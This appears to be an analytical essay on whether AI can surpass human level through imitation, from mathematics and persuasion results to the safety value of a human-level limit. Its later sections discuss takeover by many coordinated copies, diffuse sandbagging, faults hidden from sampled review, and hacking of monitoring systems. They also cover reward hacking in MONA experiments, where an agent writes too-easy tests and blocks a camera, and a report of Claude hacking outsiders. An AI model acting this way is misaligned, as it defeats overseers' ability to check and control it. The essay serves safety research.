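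The model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof checker Lean followed the next day. The delay suggests that Lean mainly confirmed a finished argument, whereas AlphaProof's searches end with a formal proof. The model could still have used Lean to test smaller steps along the way. The order is clearer for 3SUM, where Anthropic made the Lean proof only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper.

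Models can now translate a finished proof into Lean as a separate task. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to formalise the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### New ideas or new combinations

Defenders of the ceiling can reply that the models only recombine methods people invented. The 3SUM result fits this well, since its main ingredients were more than 40 years old. A former student of Vassilevska Williams had also written notes by 2023 on the approach Claude later used. In October 2026 she gave the notes and Coppersmith's paper to two publicly available Claude models and asked them to refute some related conjectures. Each did so in under half an hour, and one more prompt led to the fast algorithm. Without the notes,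 both models failed in all three of their attempts. The approach in the notes therefore mattered a great deal, and people would quite possibly have reached the result themselves with a little more persistence.

The result about zeros above 7/8 also used existing tools. The paper presents its main contribution as making two known methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for studying primes. Leech and colleagues quote one view that it contains "nothing much" original, but also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

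Some of the combinations surprised the people who had invented the techniques being combined. Proofs and Prompts also quotes the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He also noted that mathematicians themselves are often said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

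If recombination can produce all these results, it gives little reason to think AI can't go beyond what humans have already found. The reply is more plausible as the weaker claim that AI can't go beyond what humans could find with more time, and the 3SUM case supports that claim. The Unique Games proof is the best evidence against even the weaker claim, if Moshkovitz's impression of its code is right. But people might still have found another proof, perhaps the more natural one she has in mind.

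The models have also begun to build on their own results. One of the October papers settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way. The model's proof does not need such a definition, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. These two layers are a small start compared with Byrnes's sealed-box test, which would require this kind of accumulation to continue for centuries, but they are more than a model could produce by rearranging what people had already proved.

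### A record that needed no new idea

The September 2026 factoring record is a useful contrast. An RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, which the solver must find. The public record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

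In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. A team of good engineers with the same chips could probably have done the same. The result goes beyond the human record because nobody had publicly factored such a large number before, but it is little evidence of whether AI can have ideas that people can't. It does show that much of the human record is limited by how much skilled work people have been willing to put in. A model that never had a new idea could still break many records of this kind because its work is cheap.

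### Counterexamples and easy checking

djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues got a similar figure for the October release, 78 of 372 results (21%). These figures count against another reply, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need only a lucky find and no general theory. That suspicion was reasonable in May, when the first major result was a counterexample.

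Counterexamples can also be very hard to find. A program can check a cap set directly, but it can't test Claude's transformation of Hilbert space against every subspace because there are infinitely many, so Claude had to prove that none of them works.

The most serious reply is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, so developers can train models on huge numbers of scored attempts. The models behind the 2026 proofs have probably had a great deal of this training, which goes beyond imitation. Their success is therefore stronger evidence against the conclusion that language models stay near human level than against the premise that imitation alone can't take them further.

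The ease of checking proofs doesn't explain how a model that starts from human text could be limited to near human level and still solve these problems. Human mathematicians could check proofs too, yet they failed to solve these problems for decades. If starting from human text imposed such a limit, it should have applied in mathematics as well. Easy checking is a better reason to limit how far we generalize from these results, since models may surpass the human record only in subjects where a program can score their practice.

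## Whether the gains reach work that no program can check

No program can determine which of two arguments for a policy is better, but researchers can measure which one changes more minds. By that measure, AI already outperforms professional persuaders, at least in text conversations.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with that of participants who chatted about something unrelated.

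| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two studies) | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn cash bonuses. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

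The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

At equal speed, the AI was about as persuasive as the best-prepared people, as expected if there is an imitation ceiling. But nobody has to slow a model down, so a ceiling on the quality of each sentence would not necessarily keep the model's results near human level.

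The AI's advantage extended to donations of real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. All these conversations were between strangers and in writing, so canvassers might do better face to face.

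*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements made by people, in experiments with 19,145 participants.

In everyday use, a chatbot may rarely get the chance to persuade anyone. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it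 by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Basic income never came up for 40% of the users in the covert group, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot was also supposed to mention basic income only in passing, at most once per session. The experiment had no human persuaders, and a person under the same restrictions might have done no better. It is therefore evidence about how often chances to persuade arise, and leaves the comparison of skill by Hackenburg and colleagues standing.

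### Freelance projects, mergeable code and forecasts

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

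This is extremely fast progress, but the scores are still within what the ceiling allows. A perfect imitator of the freelancers would produce work as good as theirs on average, so it should match or beat the professional's version on at least half the projects. That threshold would be lower if the professional versions were unusually good. Only a score well above it would suggest that AI had become better than the people it learned from.

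Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the official version, which ordinary software tests don't measure. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject changes from good human programmers, so we can't tell how the model compares with them without their score on the same tasks.

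Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, but this may take months. In comparisons from summer 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as expert forecasters. In one of those comparisons, the experts had been well ahead a year earlier. If AI stopped improving now, the cause could be an imitation ceiling, or it could be that nobody can predict these events much better. A clear AI lead over the experts would rule out both explanations.

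### Long research tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

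The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

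Figures from inside the AI companies are lower than METR's main result would suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's measurements from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That would put their time horizon on this work at very roughly two to four hours, far below 27.

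In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from METR's data and a general index of AI ability are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the estimation, since METR did not measure the longer horizons directly.

Errors in METR's human completion times could explain only a small part of it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

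Whether a program can check the work doesn't fully explain the gap either. OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models, even though a program can check much of that work. Real tasks are probably harder partly because they involve large existing systems and incomplete instructions.

### What could replace a verifier

One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. The criteria for a legal memo might include citing the leading cases and answering the main counterargument. A memo could do both and still misread the cases. An answer also earns no credit for a strength the rubric's author never thought of, so training on the rubric may keep a model close to the author's idea of good work.

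A model can also judge answers without a list. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes several weaknesses of this approach. Model judges tend to prefer their own answers, and the order of the answers can affect their choice. A minor rewording can substantially change a reward model's score. As training changes the model, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the scores become less reliable.

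A judge can be quite noisy and still be useful. Suppose its score for an answer is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances Q and E. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many answers, the share of its apparent advantage that is real is on average

Q / (Q + E)

If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers does, half of the top-scoring answer's apparent advantage is real, and choosing from more attempts still improves the result. Training breaks the assumption that the errors are independent. If the judge overrates long answers, the model learns to write long ones, and its scores rise while the quality stays the same.

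Some methods work without a judge by rewarding a model for giving the same answer in several attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists them among the methods whose rewards come from the model itself. These methods can make a model more consistent, but they also reward any mistake it repeats across attempts.

Real-world outcomes provide independent evidence, but they are often slow and noisy. Suppose a business strategy raises a company's chance of surviving from 50% to 55%. An experiment would need about 1,600 companies with the strategy and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Training a model on such outcomes would also require waiting years for each one.

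Persuasion gives results within minutes, so a developer could easily reward a model for changing people's minds. But those results can be a poor guide to what the developer wants. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Rewarding a model for the immediate change would not encourage truthful claims or lasting persuasion.

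### Whether practice on mathematics and code carries over

Developers would depend less on these substitutes if RL on mathematics and code also made models better at other work. The evidence so far is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch AI notes that recent RL has not focused on this kind of work. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

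The gains on freelance projects and on designing tests are consistent with RL on checkable work carrying over to other work. They could equally come from better pretraining or from RL with rubrics and model judges, because the companies change many parts of training at once. Skills don't always carry over even within mathematics, as the OMEGA problems showed.

A controlled experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would give two copies of a base model the same later training, except that one would also get a large amount of RL on mathematics and code. Experts would then grade both copies' legal advice, historical arguments and research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra training improved this work about as much as it improved answers to new mathematics problems, it would be hard to argue that the gains are limited to work a program can check.

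### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the surge in mathematics to reach AI research even if models remain weak at some kinds of judgement. He predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that by 2030 it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

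Patel accepts that AI has contributed far more proofs to mathematics than new theories or questions. Mathematicians care about these because they want to understand their subject. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. He thinks much of the progress will come from persistence and from connecting known ideas, as in mathematics. As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, two years earlier.

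AI already seems to be speeding up this research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

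The harder step in Patel's argument is from AI research to every other field. Automated researchers might find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples, but the models would still need some, and the researchers couldn't make a five-year medical trial finish sooner. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack "basic learning capabilities", and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on people or AIs developing those capabilities soon.

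Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait than Daniel Kokotajlo does for AI that is better than any human expert. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces such AI before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their forecasts are closer than the dates 2029 and 2040 suggest, because 20% is a substantial chance and full automation may require much more than matching experts.

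Patel's forecast would gain support if AI-designed tests became good enough for METR's researchers to use regularly, or if time horizons on real work inside the companies began to catch up with METR's. The strongest evidence would be a training method, found mostly by AI, that made models clearly better than leading experts in a field with few checkable answers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so a real advance might take a while to recognise.

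Erdil's forecast would gain support if AI kept solving famous mathematical problems for several more years while its results on expert-graded work levelled off near those of good professionals. It would also gain support if the speed-up at Anthropic stayed near a factor of two. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both are at least as likely under Patel's forecast, so neither would do much to settle the disagreement.

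## How much safety a human-level limit would give

If Erdil's forecast is more accurate than Patel's, AI may spend years near the level of good professionals. People who find this prospect reassuring expect four benefits from it. Experts could check an AI system's work, and people could foresee its plans. Progress would be gradual enough for society to adjust. Human-level AI could also help with safety research before anyone built something stronger.

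### Checking the work and foreseeing the plans

If the ceiling holds in every field, a good enough expert could follow any piece of the system's reasoning, but might not have time to. Someone who read 400 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 16 years to read the 13 million lines of Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody has to read that proof, because Lean checks it, but most software and nearly all advice have no such checker.

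People would therefore check a sample. Suppose they read a random 1% of the system's work and notice half of the faults in what they read, so any one fault has a 0.5% chance of coming to light. If the system makes the same kind of fault in 1,000 places, the chance that people notice it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99.3%

A single planted fault would escape detection 99.5% of the time. Hiding one doesn't take superhuman skill. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write code that looked harmless to other programmers but misbehaved.

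Even if the ceiling holds, overseers may also fail to foresee a system's plan that some other person could have thought of. Coups and frauds have often surprised equally clever people whose job was to prevent them. Overseers can improve their chances by having other people, or copies of the same system, look for ways of doing harm, and then blocking whatever they find. This is much more promising with a ceiling, because the defenders could in principle think of any attack, though they would still have to think of it first.

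### Very many copies at human level

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later co-wrote Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, argues that AI at human level could still overpower everyone. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Karnofsky's blog, imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training it would cost far more than running it. Once training ended, the developer could use the same computing power to run copies for a year:

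number of copies = computation used in training / computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies of a human-level AI could be run, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast AI progress partly from the computing power of the brain. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

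The argument assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate. Karnofsky defers the reasons to later essays and asks only whether the copies would succeed. People could try to switch off the servers, but the copies might bribe, threaten or persuade some people into renting other servers for them. They might also make a company's own servers appear to be doing normal work. Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have a good chance of winning, as most rebels do before a civil war, so the warning signs might come too late. Competition among companies wouldn't help if their systems sided with one another against people.

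One reply is that the number is too high for systems like today's. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token it learns from, and running it takes about two for each token it writes. The computation that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore write about 90 trillion. A copy that wrote 20 tokens a second without stopping, several times faster than people talk, would write about 630 million in a year, so there would be

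90 trillion / 630 million ≈ 140,000 copies

This is less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and roughly the workforce of a very large company. The true number would be higher, because developers own far more computing power than a single training run uses. Heavy RL also raises it, because it increases the compute used for training without increasing the compute needed to write each token. Even so, a human-level system would probably begin as something like a powerful organisation and need time to rival civilisation.

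Large plots are also easier to expose. If each of the 140,000 copies had to do one suspicious thing, the reviewers in the earlier example would expect to catch about 700 of them. But people can't read even 1% of what so many fast copies write, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. This defence fails if those systems join the plot, as Karnofsky assumes they would.

Whether copies of a model share a hostile goal matters more than exactly how many copies there are. A model that faithfully imitates many different people would presumably disagree with itself as people do, and Cohen and Hutter argue that very few people would accept human extinction. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a bad goal in one is probably in all of them. If Byrnes is right that RL pushes models towards ruthlessness, limiting their ability to human level would not prevent that.

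### Gradual progress and help with safety research

Defenders of the ceiling expected the upheaval between AI with large effects and AI far beyond people to last several years rather than weeks. A limit on each copy's ability makes that more likely, but it doesn't limit how fast the copies run or how many of them do AI research. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are already advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

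Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws two separate conclusions from this finding. It is a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research fully sooner. It is only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards until it reaches superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow things down. In a simple model, if extra labour can't shorten a share s of research time, no amount of it can speed research up by more than

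1 / s

If AI labour alone had doubled the speed, s could be at most one half. If s were 20%, progress could speed up at most fivefold, and five years of progress in one year would not feel gradual. With the ceiling still in place, much of that progress would go into making copies cheaper and more numerous, which would bring Karnofsky's figures closer.

The same copies could work on safety, and a long period at human level would give them time to do a lot of it. But people would need to trust the results, and safety research is often hard to check. A model with bad goals might deliberately do slightly worse work across so many tasks that no single failure stood out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this "diffuse sandbagging" and describes catastrophic harm from it as likely to be mitigated.

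Developers could also have the copies work on getting past the ceiling. Even if systems that learn by imitation are limited to human level, they could still help invent the new type of AI that Byrnes expects to replace them. Whether the ceiling allows more time for safety work therefore depends on how developers divide the copies between safety research and research on that new type of AI.

### If AI is superhuman only where answers can be checked

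AI might instead exceed human level only in fields where a program can score its attempts. This is close to the situation in late 2026, when AI has gone well beyond the human record in mathematics, but its forecasts and freelance work are nearer to professional level.

Checking still works in this case, but it covers less. Lean can still confirm a theorem, but passing tests doesn't show that a program does nothing else. If a superhuman programmer hid something in the code, only a test that happened to check for it would reveal it.

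Overseers' ability to foresee what a model will do is weakened more, because computer security is one of the fields where answers can be checked. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so developers can reward a model for successful ones in a simulation. A model that was superhuman only in such fields could therefore be superhuman at breaking into computers, including the ones that contain and monitor it. Its overseers might fail to foresee such an attack even if they could predict its political strategy quite well.

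Models have already hacked outsiders without permission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the company, in a letter to Congress, attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked people to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

Progress in fields where results can be checked can be sudden, as it was in mathematics, and AI research may see a similar surge next, as Patel expects. Some safety work can also be checked, such as proving that software has no flaw of a certain kind. But no program can determine whether a model has good goals or only behaves well while people watch. If AI research did surge, AI would give superhuman help with making models more capable but only roughly human-level help with making them safe, so the benefit for safety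 research could become a disadvantage.

If an AI system exceeded the human-level limit in every field, people could still rely on automatic checks and whatever safety research they had already finished, but they could no longer count on understanding the system's reasons or foreseeing its plans.

### Choosing from the best human-like actions

Developers who don't expect a natural limit to last could impose an artificial one. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as an imitator's probabilities for what a person would do. It ranks actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. An ordinary optimiser would instead take whichever action has the highest expected score, however strange.

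If the base distribution gives an action the probability γ(a), the quantilizer gives it at most γ(a)/q. For any kind of harm h that is never negative, this means

E[h, quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[h, base]

where E is the expected value. Nobody has to know what h is for this to hold, so developers don't need to list every way the system could do damage.

Suppose one human-like action in 100,000 causes $1 million of damage, an average of $10 per action. A quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most $1,000 of damage per action on average, and its typical choice scores better than 99.5% of what people would do. With q = 1 in 100,000, the bound rises to $1 million, which would allow the system to cause the damage every time.

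Inference-time search has a similar bound. Choosing the best of n attempts by an imitator makes any particular action at most n times as likely, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most n. Finding a rare idea can take thousands of attempts, which raises the bound on expected harm by the same factor. A quantilizer can therefore do somewhat better than people at a modest risk, but developers have to give up most of the protection to get discoveries that people almost never make.

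The bound also applies only to a single choice. If a system makes ten choices in a row with q = 10% each time, it can make a particular series of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as an imitator would, even though each choice looks ordinary. Developers could instead apply the quantilizer once to whole plans, but an imitator rarely writes an excellent plan from start to finish.

### Penalties for leaving human behaviour

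Chatbot developers commonly use a looser limit, the penalty on a policy's KL divergence from a reference model. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a divergence of log(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its base. An RL policy with the same divergence can behave far more strangely, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier the policy has made its actions. The policy could act like the imitator 99% of the time and use its whole allowance on one very unusual action. If the imitator gives that action a probability p and the policy takes it 1% of the time, the allowance permits

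0.01 × log(0.01 / p) ≈ 4.6

which makes the action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as before. The quantilizer could make it at most 100 times as likely.

Both limits depend on how good the imitator is. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an imitator may give some probability to things people would never do. If it gives one of these actions a probability of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 1% is allowed to take that action every time. The bound on harm then holds relative to the imitator, but not relative to the people it imitates. A more faithful imitator would reduce the problem, but developers can't easily check how faithful it is in situations that no person has been in.

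### Rewarding one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to limit plans instead of individual actions. Their method, *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what counts as success for each step. Ordinary RL credits a step with the rewards that come after it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgement, made before anyone sees the results, of how useful the step will be:

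ordinary RL: r(t) + r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + …

MONA: r(t) + approval(t)

where r(t) is the reward at step t. A model trained by MONA has no incentive to take a step now because it will make a later reward easier to obtain, unless the overseer also thinks the step is a good one.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL rewarded it if the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. Its reward went up while its programs became less likely to be correct. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model stopped making them too easy. In another experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to detect this and end the game. Ordinary RL taught the agent to block the camera and push in more boxes. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended,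 and so earned less measured reward.

In those cases the lost reward came from cheating. MONA also loses honest strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The commentators who thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake would probably have discouraged it if they had been overseers. For safety, MONA keeps the ceiling that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

It also fails to prevent some harms. A single step can be harmful, and a model may have learned harmful plans from human text before RL begins. Developers also choose how long a step is, and if a step is a whole day of coding, ordinary RL can still teach the model to scheme within that day. Shorter steps give more protection but prevent the model from learning the long tasks that customers pay for, so competition gives developers a reason to lengthen the steps.

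### When limited ability carries the safety argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on limits to the models' capabilities that nobody had imposed, and much less on safeguards or alignment training.

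The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

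The danger of relying on limited ability is easiest to see if we split the risk into three parts:

risk = P(bad goals) × P(safeguards fail) × P(the model is able to succeed)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose these are 20%, 50% and 1%, figures made up for illustration. The risk is then 0.1%. If the model improves until it would succeed half the time, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, developers would have to cut the product of the first two parts from 10% to 0.2%. An argument that depends on the third part can therefore be correct for one model and badly wrong for its successor, even if the successor's goals are no worse.

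A true imitation ceiling could keep the third part small for longer, at least until the number of copies made up for the limit. METR's conclusion about the July models doesn't depend on such a ceiling and gives no reason to expect one. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

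Tests can also stop showing where a model's limits are before the model becomes dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Using other evidence too, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had since saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

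Official risk ratings have also started to rise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

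METR's trend gives a rough idea of how long the argument might last. If the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured keep doubling every 3.6 months, public models will go from 27 hours to a working month of about 160 hours in

3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9 months

If the horizon started at about three hours, which is closer to what OpenAI measured on its own research, and grew equally fast, it would take about 21 months. Both figures are for succeeding half the time on isolated tasks, so reliable work on real projects could come later. Once models can do such work, showing that the risk is low will require much better evidence about their goals and safeguards than METR found in October.
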